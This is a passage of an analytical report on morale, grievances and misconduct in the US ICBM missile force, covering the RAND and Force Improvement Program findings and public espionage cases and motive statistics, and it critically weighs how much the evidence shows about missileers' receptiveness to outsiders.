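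The study gives little information about whether missileers lacked close ties, because nobody asked them how lonely they were or how many friends they had. Five of the 13 wrote something positive about their coworkers, the highest share of any military group, although four complained about coworkers. The positive comments fit the strong peer loyalty that Holmes's team later found.

One questionnaire item did address isolation caused by secrecy. It asked how much people minded being unable to discuss their classified jobs with friends and family. Unfortunately, the researchers did not publish the answers, which would have been useful because a missileer can have plenty of friends and still have nobody outside the force to talk to about a bad day at work.

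Missileers leaned toward agreeing that they were often really bored at work (3.5 out of 5) and often overwhelmed (3.3), which makes sense in a job that alternates between waiting and alarms. The junior guards were considerably more bored, at 4.3. The cooks reported little boredom, at 2.2, yet they had the same burnout score as the other two groups. Boredom is therefore not necessary for burnout in the missile field, and the two may affect how someone responds to an outsider in different ways.

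### Grievances against leaders

Complaints about leadership distinguished the missileers from the other groups more than boredom or confinement did. In written comments, 12 of the 13 missileers criticized their leaders or their organization's culture, a larger share than in any other group. The researchers had not expected the subject to come up so often and had few questions about it, so prompting explains little of this result.

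One of the few relevant items was about whether it would be bad to tell a supervisor which parts of the job bothered them. Missileers averaged 4.4 out of 5, a full point above the next-highest group, but pressure to be perfect was common throughout the missile field. Maintenance team chiefs felt that pressure slightly more than missileers, at 4.6, yet their burnout score was only 2.8. The pressure may be easier to bear when people can complain about it.

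The complaints came from people in several occupations. Participants said supervisors second-guessed routine decisions and cared mainly about protecting their own careers. One wrote that officers were so micromanaged that they had no room to develop until about three months before they left the base. Others objected that people who worked hard had to stay in the missile field, while those who got into trouble were transferred. Some said that when senior leaders asked for opinions, others in the chain of command pressed them to keep quiet. Several did not expect the RAND study to change anything.

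These are grievances because people believed that the organization was treating them unfairly. The changes they wanted were fairly conventional. On a list of possible improvements, missileers gave the highest ratings to better equipment, more chances for advancement and more recognition from the rest of the Air Force. These answers look more like frustrated ambition than disloyalty, because people who want an organization's recognition have not given up on it.

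The missileers themselves were more ambivalent about the mission. They agreed almost unanimously that others in the Air Force did not understand how important their work was, rating that statement 4.8 out of 5. Yet they gave only 3.3 to the statement that their job was important, a lower score than any other military group gave except the cooks. Andrew Neal, who had just finished a four-year tour at Warren, told the Associated Press that his peers acknowledged the importance of nuclear weapons but considered the threat of full-scale nuclear war "simply non-existent", CBS News reported.

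Hardison and colleagues heard that some people avoided doctors and counselors because a PRP suspension could make them look as if they were being punished or force a coworker to give up a day off. One man needed marriage counseling but was ashamed to tell his commander. Another participant believed that going to mental health meant "you're done". These accounts give some reason to think that people in the missile force might prefer to confide in someone with no connection to the Air Force. However, the published comments do not identify these people as missileers, and nobody asked them where they turned instead.

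People also held things back from the researchers. The cheating at Malmstrom had been under way for about a year when the focus groups met, but none of the published comments mentions it, which is not surprising given that perhaps four or five Malmstrom missileers took part. Still, people may complain freely about their commanders in a confidential session but keep quiet about their own and their friends' wrongdoing. An improper relationship with an outsider would be at least as hard to admit.

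### Misconduct rates and the Air Force's reply

The draft study also contained the figures behind Carey's request. In the missile force, according to CBS News, courts-martial per person were more than double the Air Force rate, at 129 percent above it in 2011 and 145 percent in 2012. Administrative punishments were 29 percent above the Air Force rate in 2011 and 23 percent in 2012. Reported spousal abuse peaked at 21 cases per 1,000 people in 2010, about double the Air Force rate of 10.3, and fell to 12.4 by 2012.

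These figures are alarming, but they are very weak evidence about missileers. Hardison and colleagues' charts cover everyone at the three bases, including bomber personnel at Minot. That is around 11,600 people, about one in 25 of whom were missileers. Most of the others were enlisted, and many were in their first term of service. Young men get into more trouble than older people or women, so a force with more of them will have higher rates even if the job has no effect. The researchers had no time to adjust for age, sex or occupation.

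A single large case can also distort a normally low rate. Part of the rise in courts-martial came from the breakup of one drug ring whose members had used synthetic cannabis.

The researchers argued that even average rates would be worrying, because the PRP is supposed to admit only reliable people. That is a fair point about the people the PRP covers, but it doesn't apply to the cooks and facility managers, who are outside the program, or to the many others at the bases whose work has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

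Air Force Global Strike Command responded to the Associated Press story within days. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Sheets, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?* (2013) that the misconduct rates were falling. Nonjudicial punishments, which commanders can impose without a trial, had dropped below the Air Force average in 2013. Courts-martial and spousal abuse were also declining but remained above average.

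Falling punishment rates are only partly reassuring, because they can reflect poor detection as well as better conduct. Dozens of missileers were cheating at Malmstrom in 2013, but none of them appeared in that year's statistics for cheating.

Sheets also pointed out that the Air Force had far larger surveys than RAND's, including one set with more than 3,500 participants and another with more than 7,000. In those surveys, morale at the missile wings was neutral to fairly positive, close to the Air Force average. Hardison and colleagues, who had seen recent surveys of the same kinds, wrote that some aspects of morale were lower than in the Air Force as a whole. Both descriptions can be true if the missile wings scored low on a few questions but near the Air Force average overall.

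The larger surveys are not necessarily better evidence than the focus groups. They cover the wings as a whole, so the average could hide a few hundred unhappy missileers. Some focus group participants also said they did not answer Air Force surveys honestly because they doubted that their answers were confidential or would change anything. But the 13 participants were volunteers, and could easily have been gloomier than their colleagues. The researchers suggested giving the same people both a survey and a confidential interview and comparing their answers, which would have been the right way to find out which evidence is better.

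Morale was probably middling across the missile wings and worse among missileers. The security lieutenants' answers support this, as does the later finding by Holmes's team that missileers widely distrusted their leaders. A sample of 13 people is too small to show how much worse missileers' morale was.

### Older surveys and the officers who had not chosen the job

Dissatisfaction in the missile force predated 2012. In 2009 the Air Force surveyed its members about what would make them stay or leave. Many of the complaints were the same ones RAND later heard: poor equipment, lost days off, the burdens of the PRP and feeling stuck in the same job. Officials proposed extra pay, a medal and more rotation between jobs. By the time of the RAND study, the Air Force had changed some assignment policies but adopted none of the other proposals.

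In 2011 the Defense Science Board reported that constant inspections made people feel that their leaders did not trust them. Two years later it found that morale was improving but that people were skeptical about promises of further improvement. People who have answered the same questions several times with little result have reason to be skeptical, and the repeated questioning may itself have become a grievance.

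Researchers were interested in missileers' attitudes long before that. Schlukbier (1971) studied them in a University of Montana thesis, *Job attitudes of missile launch officers*. In the 1980s, an Air Force major, Huffime, returned to the subject in *Job Attitudes of SAC Missile Officers*, reasoning that attitudes affect how people perform their work. Both wrote while Strategic Air Command still ran the missile force, before the post-Cold War years of neglect that Fujii-Takamoto and Lowther describe, but their interest in the subject does not show that morale was already low.

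An earlier survey of more than 400 military personnel at Warren found that about a quarter reported significant work stress, and 15 percent said it caused them significant emotional distress. The military personnel were more likely than civilian workers to report job stress. But the respondents came from the base's military population, and comparing them with civilians cannot separate the effects of missile work from those of military life.

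The largest sample made up only of missileers comes from Ewing, who served a four-year tour at Minot and surveyed 99 launch officers there for a doctoral dissertation published in 2010. That would be about half the wing's missileers if Minot had as many as Malmstrom. Of the 99, 71 had not chosen the assignment, which makes it easier to believe that none of Holmes's trainees wanted to be missileers.

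The 71 were not necessarily unhappy, since an officer can come to like a job he did not pick. Ewing also examined whether officers' scores on a month's tests depended on having chosen the job or on causality orientation, the degree to which a person acts from his own interests and values or in response to rewards and pressure. Neither factor predicted scores by itself. Officers who leaned toward acting from their own interests scored higher, but only among those who had received the assignment they wanted.

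As a group, the reluctant officers scored no worse on tests than the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But test scores were a poor measure of commitment, because even an officer who hated the job wanted the high marks that could get him out of the capsule.

### What the studies did not ask

None of these studies was designed to measure how receptive people were to outsiders. Hardison and colleagues did not ask whether people confided in anyone outside the force, whether they welcomed contact from strangers or whether a sympathetic listener could change their minds. Ewing collected data on choice, orientation and test scores. The 2009 survey covered pay, assignments, equipment and other reasons to stay or leave.

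Burnout scores also can't reliably show who is receptive to outside influence, because officers with the same score may respond differently. An exhausted officer may want company or may want to be left alone to sleep. An officer who believes that complaining to a supervisor is dangerous may look for a safer listener or may have learned to keep his thoughts to himself.

To tell them apart, a survey would have needed to ask missileers about their close relationships, whom they talked to when work went badly and how they felt about confiding in someone new, and to ask the same questions of officers of similar age in other jobs. Even then, people might not have answered truthfully about contacts they thought could get them decertified. Surveys from these years also came too early to ask about AI companions, which are available at any hour and do not require a missileer to trust another person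 with a secret.

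## The Force Improvement Program and conditions since 2014

In February 2014, while Holmes's team was still investigating the cheating at Malmstrom, Global Strike Command began the Force Improvement Program (FIP) by asking people throughout the missile force what was wrong with their jobs. The resulting reforms changed how missileers train, when they rest and how long they stay in the career field. It is harder to tell whether the reforms made them happier, because officials published far more about the changes than about how crews felt afterward.

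### How the program worked

Wilson modeled the FIP on a Navy program. His 69-person group came from missile operations, maintenance, security, support and helicopter units. It also included Navy submariners and B-2 and B-52 crew members, who could notice things that missileers no longer found odd.

*Force Improvement Program team moving forward* (Pampe, 2014) reports that the command's analysts and outside behavioral experts wrote questions about morale, leadership, working conditions and job satisfaction. Airmen and junior officers then put the questions to their peers at the three missile bases. They interviewed 835 people. Wilson said at the Department of Defense briefing in March that they had also collected nearly 2,000 surveys from the field, leaders and families. These numbers cover every occupation in the missile force, so they don't show how many missileers took part.

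The teams presented their recommendations directly to Wilson and to Major General Jack Weinstein, the commander of 20th Air Force. The two generals spent about three days reviewing the list, and nobody below them could reject anything on it. The procedure itself addressed a grievance, because people had told RAND about pressure to keep quiet.

Officials put the number of recommendations at more than 300, about 350 or nearly 400. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Update on Findings and Recommendations of the 2014 Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2016), the record of a June 2015 hearing, Weinstein gave Congress a raw list of more than 400 entries and explained that removing duplicates left about 350. "More than 300" seems to be a looser description of the same list. Wilson's "nearly 400" also included the results of Holmes's investigation, which produced about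 40 recommendations, according to Lowther.

The generals approved 98 percent of the recommendations, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC continues progress on Force Improvement Program initiatives*. That implies about seven refusals, which fits Weinstein's remark that you could count them on two hands. But recommendations are much easier to approve than to carry out. Lowther used the same percentage in February 2015 for recommendations that the Air Force had either carried out or was still working on.

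### What changed for the crews

Missileers had been taking three written tests a month, and commanders had come to treat simulator sessions as tests too. Weinstein put the total at 47 tests a year. By mid-2015 missileers had one closed-book test a month, limited to the most important procedures, and two simulator sessions, one of which the crew chose. Formal evaluations moved to a cycle of about 18 months. The written tests also became pass or fail, so a missed question could no longer keep anyone from being promoted. This removed one of the main pressures behind the cheating.

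The Air Force also gave crew commanders responsibility for training their deputies and moved instructors into the missile squadrons. Wing and group commanders began to pull alerts themselves. Captain Kristin Selvidge, who had served at Malmstrom since 2011, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the Missile Force* (2016) that junior officers used to find senior leaders intimidating and were often "afraid to ask a question". She found the new leaders more approachable and respected them more for working in the field. Selvidge was speaking on the record about her own commanders and was unlikely to criticize them harshly, but the change she described concerns the problem that had bothered missileers most in the RAND study.

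The alert schedule improved too. Previously, an officer who went out on Monday and drove back on Tuesday was due at work on Wednesday. The new schedule gave officers that Wednesday off. Weinstein told the committee that when a visiting four-star general asked a crew member what the best part of her job was, she said it was the schedule.

Alerts still lasted 24 hours. Representative Jackie Speier compared them with the long shifts that hospitals had once required of young doctors, and asked for the studies that supported the practice. Weinstein cited none in his written answer. He wrote that one officer could sleep while the other watched, so sleep deprivation was "highly unlikely". This is hard to reconcile with the poor sleep that missileers had reported to RAND.

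Under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), an off-base dental appointment could previously lead to automatic suspension. After the change, commanders presumed people were fit for duty unless they had reason to think otherwise. This should have made routine medical care less disruptive, but it may have done less for officers who feared they would lose their certification if they sought mental health care.

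Missileers also received incentive pay of $75 to $300 a month, depending on how many alerts they pulled beyond the standard seven. The Air Force created a medal for nuclear service. It bought 95 four-wheel-drive trucks for missile and maintenance crews, some of whom had been driving vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them. It also had the capsules deep-cleaned for the first time since their construction. Crews at Malmstrom got refrigerators, microwaves and exercise equipment underground. In late 2016, however, a squadron commander at Minot said the chairs in his crews' capsules were 50 years old.

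Most of these reforms addressed grievances but did little about confinement, and their effect on boredom was probably small. A microwave makes a quiet night more comfortable, but it doesn't give the crew more to do. If boredom makes people receptive to outsiders, the FIP left that condition mostly in place.

### A career that became harder to leave

The most far-reaching reform concerned careers. The "3+3" model kept officers in missiles longer, but many would still have had to move to other fields after their second tour. In April 2016 the Air Force announced that it wanted to end these forced transfers. General Robin Rand, then head of Global Strike Command, said in *Air Force Review of the 13N Career Field for Nuclear, Missile Operations* (2016) that the service had used young officers for four years and then forced many of them out, which "no other career field does".

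Under the new plan, the Air Force would recruit fewer missileers and keep all of them after their first assignment. It hoped to stop the transfers as early as 2019. A colonel at Minot said officers who joined in fiscal year 2017 or later would stay in the field for the rest of their careers, although a few could apply for other training, such as flight school or law school.

The reform is a sensible way to provide experienced supervisors, whose absence had contributed to the cheating. It also helps officers who like the work, many of whom had been unable to stay. But most of the launch officers Ewing surveyed at Minot had not chosen the job, and the old system at least gave reluctant lieutenants a date when it would probably end. For them, a permanent career in missiles could be a new grievance unless the Air Force became better at recruiting people who wanted to be there.

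The independent review for the Department of Defense proposed that officers leaving missiles after their first tour name three preferred career paths and be guaranteed one. Weinstein told the committee that on the latest assignment board more than 80 percent of missileers had received one of their top three choices, including everyone in the top half. If the overall share was just over 80 percent, the share in the bottom half was just over 60 percent. Most officers therefore got one of their choices, but those in the bottom half, who most needed a way out, were less likely to.

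### What the Air Force spent

In March 2014 the Air Force had $19 million for the FIP's immediate needs, such as capsule repairs, and 20th Air Force had found another $3 million for quality of life. It had identified $154 million in further needs. For 2015 it requested $455 million, but that was to sustain the missile squadrons, helicopters and communications. By November, it had moved more than $160 million to urgent shortfalls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts* (2014). Global Strike Command also received funding for 1,102 new posts. More than 700 went to 20th Air Force, though these included guards, technicians and supply staff as well as missileers.

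The Department of Defense then added $8 billion to its five-year plan in response to two wider reviews of the nuclear forces. In September 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said at Minot that $10 billion had gone into the nuclear mission over the previous two years, and that the administration wanted $108 billion more over the next five. These sums cover much more than the missile crews, and most of the money probably had little to do with daily life in a capsule.

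Spending still mattered to morale because crews had learned to judge their leaders by it, and a new truck was fairly good evidence that someone had listened to them. The independent reviewers described a "say-do gap" in which senior officials called the nuclear mission uniquely important while the people who performed it lacked parts, staff and working vehicles.

### Testing the program against later evidence

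Weinstein said the two Defense Department reviews, one internal and one independent, agreed with the Air Force's studies on more than 90 percent of points. But four sets of investigators had visited the same three wings within four months, and the independent reviewers knew about the FIP, so the agreement is better evidence for the diagnosis than for the remedies.

The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) also lists known problems that officials had tried to fix, only to make them worse or create new ones. By one congressional count, the department had sponsored 24 reports on its nuclear forces in nine years. Yisroel Brumer, the official tracking the new reforms, told the committee that the services had treated earlier recommendations as boxes to check. He also said that it was easy to confirm that new equipment had been delivered but much harder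 to measure a change in attitudes.

Courts-martial are one of the few outcomes with published figures from before and after the FIP. Weinstein gave the committee these numbers for all airmen in 20th Air Force:

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015, to July 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts-martial in 20th Air Force | 15 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 17 | 9 |
| Rate per 1,000 airmen in 20th Air Force | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
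| Rate per 1,000 airmen across the Air Force | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The court-martial rate fell considerably, but it had been falling for two years before the FIP began. In 2014 it fell more steeply than the rate across the Air Force. If 20th Air Force had only matched the general decline that year, it would have had about 22 courts-martial instead of 17. A difference of five cases could easily be due to chance, and some of the trials in 2014 must have concerned offenses committed before the program started.

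In 2015, 20th Air Force's court-martial rate was probably still slightly above the Air Force average, although the 2015 column shows it as lower. The column probably compares a part-year rate with a full-year one. Nine cases among roughly 7,500 people in less than seven months is 1.2 per 1,000, which at the same pace would be about 2.2 over a full year, the same as in 2014. The Air Force rate of 1.8 looks like a full-year rate, since otherwise courts-martial across the service would have had to rise by more than 80 percent.

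These figures, like the misconduct rates in RAND's draft, mostly cover people other than missileers. Of 13 recent cases that Weinstein listed separately, ten involved enlisted airmen and three involved officers.

Retention is no better as a measure of morale, because it can rise when the rules change even if officers are unhappy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that more officers were staying in the missile field and presented this as a sign that the reforms were working, but the Air Force had recently stopped making so many of them leave.

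Direct accounts of morale were favorable. Lowther went back to the three wings a year after his first visit, interviewed more than 50 people and found a "stark contrast". Weinstein told the committee that there had been a "huge morale problem" before the changes but not since. Both men had reasons to see improvement, since Lowther had worked on the original investigation and Weinstein was responsible for the results. Lowther also reported that some experienced missileers feared the next commander or Air Force secretary would move the money elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War.

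The most direct way to measure change since 2014 would be to ask missileers the FIP's original questions again. The Defense Department instead relied heavily on the climate surveys that commanders use to check on their own units. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined results from security units and concluded that the data were unreliable for tracking the reforms. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the surveys had no category for morale before 2020, their questions changed repeatedly, and some answers were filed under the wrong unit. The Air Force response rate averaged 37 percent from 2014 to 2019.

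GAO also tracked the follow-up to the two Defense Department reviews, which officials had broken down into 247 actions. By April 2016 the department had closed 20 of them, according to GAO's *Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Reviews*. Officials expected measurable improvement in about three years, but thought it would take 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and find out whether they had worked. By May 2021 the department had closed 165 actions. Closing an action is supposed to require evidence that the underlying problem is gone. That is a stricter standard than the approvals the FIP reported, but it means less where the evidence comes from the climate surveys.

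Even with good surveys, the FIP's effects would have been hard to isolate because it had no comparison group. The Air Force reformed all three missile wings at about the same time and began a similar program for its bomber force within months. Meanwhile, it replaced most of Malmstrom's leaders, and Russia's annexation of Crimea made nuclear deterrence seem more relevant. The program also began at a low point, when some recovery was likely anyway. If one wing had adopted the new alert schedule a year before the others, the Air Force could have learned much more about the schedule's effects.

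It is still reasonable to think that some of the reforms helped. An extra day off after an alert is welcome, and people who no longer compete over test scores have one less reason to resent their commanders. However, the evidence does not show how much morale rose, how much of the rise came from the FIP, or how long it lasted.

### Drugs, contamination and aging equipment

Misconduct continued after the reforms. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that airmen at F. E. Warren had used and distributed LSD in 2015 and 2016. The Air Force disciplined 14 people, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug. As at Malmstrom, an airman's phone use led investigators to the misconduct, in this case through a careless post on social media. The ring centered on enlisted guards rather than missileers, so the case is better evidence that groups of young people at a missile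 base can still hide misconduct than that missile crews were unhappy.

A more serious grievance concerns health. In early 2023, Global Strike Command began studying cancer in the missile community after former Malmstrom missileers reported cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. That summer, the Air Force found polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, above the federal cleanup threshold in two of Malmstrom's capsules. Contamination was also found at F. E. Warren in 2026.

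Finding a contaminant does not establish that it caused anyone's cancer, but a missileer can feel wronged before that question is settled. People in the RAND focus groups had complained about the capsules' air a decade earlier. A worry about cancer, unlike a complaint about old chairs, can last long after an officer has left the missile field, and new trucks and incentive pay do not relieve it.

The equipment problem will last longer than the Air Force had planned. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970. In 2014 missileers had little confidence that a replacement would ever arrive, and Lowther wrote that some observers would treat the next missile as a test of the Air Force's commitment to the force. The Air Force is developing the Sentinel as a replacement, but in July 2024 the Pentagon put the program's cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent above the earlier estimate, and expected a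 delay of several years. In 2025 GAO reported that the Minuteman III might have to remain in service until 2050.

Crew schedules have changed again since the FIP. Week-long trips to the field have largely replaced the 2014 pattern of single alerts followed by a day off. The longer trips may suit an unmarried lieutenant better than one with children, since in the RAND study separation was hardest on families.

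Much of what outsiders know about staffing comes from security troops. They told GAO for its 2021 report that extra pay had helped morale and that their numbers had grown since 2014. They also described long hours and too few people to cover when someone was unavailable, and a few had bought cold-weather gear with their own money. Missileers may have similar complaints, but the RAND study gives reason not to assume so. It found that security lieutenants in the same fields were just as short of staff as missileers but liked their jobs much better.

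The missile force's problems in 2026 cannot show that its crews have low morale. The contamination, the aging equipment and the Sentinel delay are well documented, and an outsider could use any of them to start a sympathetic conversation with a missileer. But people can be angry about a cancer risk and still trust their crew partner, take pride in the mission and have no wish to discuss the risk with anyone outside. The military's climate surveys have included a category for morale since 2020. Results for missileers alone, compared with those of other young officers, would be better evidence of morale than any of these complaints, if enough missileers responded.

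## Recorded cases of contact between nuclear staff and outsiders

Case records can show how an unhappy missileer responds when a stranger takes an interest in him, which surveys of morale cannot. However, they cover only the few contacts that investigators hear about. Three well-documented cases involve a missile crew officer who went to the Soviet embassy, a general who kept company with strangers in Moscow, and a civilian at a nuclear headquarters who passed secrets to someone on a dating site. None of the three involved an outsider seeking out and winning over a lonely or resentful missileer.

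### A Titan officer at the Soviet embassy

Second Lieutenant Christopher Cooke was the deputy commander of a Titan missile crew at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. In late 1980 he began phoning and visiting the Soviet embassy in Washington to offer classified information. He did this on his own initiative, according to a case summary by DHRA, a Defense Department personnel agency. The information he handed over was reportedly so sensitive that the Air Force had to change the Titans' targets and codes (*No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1981).

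Cooke's case never came to trial, which is one reason his motives remain obscure. According to the chronology in *Cooke v. Orser*, the 1982 U.S. Court of Military Appeals decision that ended the prosecution, agents picked him up on May 5, 1981, and questioned him for four days without warning him of his rights. He signed a 17-page statement that largely excused his conduct. The acting head of counterintelligence at the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI) thought he might really be "a young, naive student" with academic interests, reasoning that spies don't enter the Soviet embassy through the front door.

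The agents questioning Cooke were more suspicious. On May 9 Strategic Air Command's chief lawyer told Cooke's lawyer that Cooke would not be prosecuted if he disclosed everything and passed a polygraph test. Cooke then admitted much more, and the examiners concluded that he had told the truth, but the command charged him anyway. The appeals court found that this violated his right to due process and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the charges. Cooke resigned his commission.

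Under this deal, Cooke had a strong incentive to fully disclose what he had passed on, but less reason to explain his motives honestly. DHRA's summary mentions a report that he wanted to establish his credentials with the Soviets for academic research. He had also sought work at the CIA at least twice. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, reports that he had a master's degree in international relations.

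These details suggest that Cooke was ambitious and wanted more interesting work than crew duty. He may have been bored, but neither the court's chronology nor DHRA's summary describes him as bored, lonely or angry with the Air Force. His behavior resembles that of William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee described in *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997). After the CIA passed him over for work as a case officer, Kampiles sold a stolen document to the Soviets, hoping to prove himself to his bosses by becoming a double agent. Cooke may have had a similar fantasy, but this is a guess.

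Isolation does not explain much either. McConnell is near Wichita, a sizable city, and Cooke made his visits in Washington, more than a thousand miles from his capsule. He was on leave when agents detained him. He was receptive to outsiders, but he approached them first.

As at Malmstrom three decades later, Cooke's own unit does not seem to have noticed anything. According to ClearanceJobs, his car broke down and the embassy phoned his parents' house, which alerted the FBI. That account calls for some caution because it also gets Cooke's crew position wrong. But Strategic Air Command told agents to interview a cab driver and the police officers posted at the embassy, so the important witnesses were apparently in Washington.

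DHRA's list for 1981 and 1982 includes three more servicemen in posts connected with nuclear or undersea weapons who approached the Soviets. Michael Murphy, a sailor on a ballistic missile submarine, phoned the Soviet mission to the United Nations to propose a deal. Brian Horton, who worked in a Navy branch that planned nuclear strikes, wrote to the Soviet embassy once and phoned it four times. His lawyer said he was researching a novel, while prosecutors said he wanted between $1,000 and $3,000. Brian Slavens, a Marine sentry at an undersea weapons command on Adak, a remote Alaskan island, deserted and went to the embassy to sell information about his post for $500 to $1,000.

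Slavens is the most plausible example of a remote posting contributing to an offense, but he said he wanted money. The Soviets gave him little encouragement. He spent less than half an hour in their embassy, where someone asked him to write a short account of his life and to reconsider what he was doing. His father had already warned the Marine Corps that his son planned to desert. According to DHRA, none of the three men is known to have passed classified information.

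### A general's three nights in Moscow

Major General Michael Carey, who had requested the RAND study of stress in the missile force, still commanded 20th Air Force when he led a US delegation to Russia for a nuclear security exercise in July 2013. After a member of the delegation complained about Carey's behavior, the Air Force inspector general interviewed nearly everyone who had gone.

On the first evening in Moscow, the delegation had drinks in a hotel lounge. A witness said Carey complained that his force had the worst morale in the Air Force and that his leaders were not supporting him. He had some reason to worry, because that spring the Air Force had stripped 19 launch officers at Minot of their authority to control missiles after they did poorly in part of an inspection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Shenanigans in Russia* (2013).

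Carey told investigators he did not remember saying that his superiors were not supporting him. He added that he had recently told General Welsh, the Air Force's chief of staff, that morale was "solid", according to The Moscow Times' *Fired U.S. General Misbehaved in Russia, Investigation Says*. Reuters' *U.S. general in charge of missiles fired for drinking, carousing* (2013) reports that he also disputed many other details and suggested he had drunk only moderately. The inspector general found him less credible than the other witnesses. Carey and the witness could still both have been right about morale, since a commander may be more optimistic with his boss than when drinking with colleagues.

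Around midnight Carey and a colleague went to a rooftop bar, where they met two women, one Russian and one British, who said they worked for a British travel agency, according to ABC News' *Nuclear Commander Was Drunk and Boorish on Trip to Russia* (2013). The women turned up the next evening at the restaurant where the delegation was eating. Carey joined them, danced with one, and stayed out until about 3 a.m. He spent much of the third night drinking with an Army or Air Force lieutenant colonel and a woman who sold cigars at the hotel. She asked about physics and optics, according to Military Times' *IG* (2013).

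When Carey got home, he gave all three women's business cards to OSI. In extracts from the inspector general's report published in Time's *Is This Any Way for a Nuclear-Armed U.S. Air Force General*, he says it seemed odd that the same two women had appeared twice, and that his training had warned of people "trolling for information". The inspector general concluded that it was improper for him to keep seeing women he considered suspect.

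Press accounts of the 44-page report mention no finding that Carey disclosed classified information. The closest is a remark, quoted by Military Times, that the women could easily have deduced that he was important, was probably in the Air Force, and was in Russia on official business. Officials said his behavior had not affected nuclear weapons operations, according to CNN's *U.S. nuclear general drank too much, misbehaved in Russia* (2013). It is not publicly known whether the women had any connection to an intelligence service.

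Carey lost his command and received a letter of counseling, a mild form of discipline. He retired in June 2014 with one star instead of two because he had served less than three years as a major general, according to *One Star, Not Two* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Alcohol explains Carey's behavior at least as well as grievance does. He did complain about morale, but to his own delegation, before he had met any of the women. He also had a colleague with him on each of the late nights, so he was not short of company.

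The case better illustrates how someone can welcome contact he distrusts. Carey recognized what his training had described and stayed out with the women anyway. The training may still have helped, because he reported them afterward. His delegation was also less tolerant than Malmstrom's crews. The woman who complained about him worked for the Secretary of Defense, so she had no career in the missile force to protect and probably felt little loyalty to its commander.

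### A correspondent on a dating site

David Slater's case most closely matches the worry about an attentive outsider of the three, but he was not a missileer. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel in his sixties who worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons and war plans. He worked in the logistics directorate, according to *Retired lieutenant colonel pleads guilty in Ukrainian ‘honeypot’ spy case* (Nieberg, 2025).

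From about February to April 2022, Slater exchanged messages on a foreign dating site with someone who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the charges, this person regularly asked him for secret information and called him her "secret informant love". Slater was attending classified briefings on Russia's invasion at the time. *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, Brading's account of the case for OSI, reports that he passed on details of Russian military targets and capabilities and of American officials' travel plans. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in July 2025. That October, a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $25,000 fine.

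The case shows that attention from a stranger can lead someone with a security clearance to break the law within about three months. Slater had served in the Army for about 15 years, and the only contact the charges describe is through written messages, which AI-run romance fraud also uses.

Slater's case is much weaker evidence about morale. He had held his clearance at the command for only about six months when the messages began, and neither the charges nor the accounts of his plea describe him as unhappy at work. His use of a dating site suggests that he wanted company, but millions of people who would never give away a secret want that too. He may also have wanted to help Ukraine. The disclosures that prosecutors described concerned the war, which his correspondent claimed to be living through, and not nuclear weapons. He might have refused a request for something that would plainly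 harm the United States.

### How often grievance is a motive

The cases of Cooke, Carey and Slater are too few to show how often grievance leads to espionage. Taylor and Snow examined the motives of 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. They defined disgruntlement as dissatisfaction from feeling "overlooked, overworked, and under-appreciated", much like what missileers described to RAND. Disgruntlement was the primary motive for only four of the 139, or 2.9 percent.

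The Defense Department's figures are higher. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 people who committed espionage-related offenses in that period. Herbig defines disgruntlement similarly, as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment at work, and records each person's strongest motive and any lesser ones.

| Motive | Taylor and Snow: primary motive | Herbig: sole or primary motive | Herbig: a motive of any strength |
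|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 55% | 49% | 65% |
| Ideology or divided loyalties | 24% | 25% | 31% |
| Disgruntlement | 3% | 13% | 28% |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 9% | 19% |

*Herbig's figures are shares of people, calculated from the counts for three periods. The last column adds up to more than 100 percent because many people had several motives.*

The two studies roughly agree about money and ideology but differ by a factor of four on disgruntlement as the main motive. Herbig's more recent cases can't explain the gap, because among the 142 people in that study who began before 1990, 17 (12 percent) acted solely or primarily from disgruntlement. The lists of offenders differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers judged mixed motives. A clerk who resents his low pay and sells a document could be counted under either money or disgruntlement.

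Herbig acknowledges that these judgments are subjective. The coders worked from public sources, and people who have been caught tend to describe their own motives favorably. A spy may prefer to say his employer mistreated him than admit he wanted money. The figures show at most that disgruntlement played some part in perhaps a quarter of known cases and was the main motive in considerably fewer.

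Ingratiation, the wish to please someone or win their approval, may be more relevant to an attentive outsider than disgruntlement is. In Herbig's data, it played some part for 6 of the 68 people who began spying before 1980 (9 percent) and 22 of the 67 who began in 1990 or later (33 percent). In the latest period it was slightly more common than disgruntlement. Taylor and Snow, by contrast, thought ingratiation was dying out as a motive.

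Some of this increase may be an artifact of the data. Herbig's coders recorded an average of about 1.5 motives per person in the earliest period and 2 in the latest, perhaps because more was known about recent offenders. The latest group also includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export rules or acted as foreign agents. But ingratiation also rose as a share of all motives, from 6 to 16 percent, so better records are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 7 people in the latest period acted solely or mainly from a wish to please someone. More often, that wish was combined with another motive.

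### Volunteers and recruits

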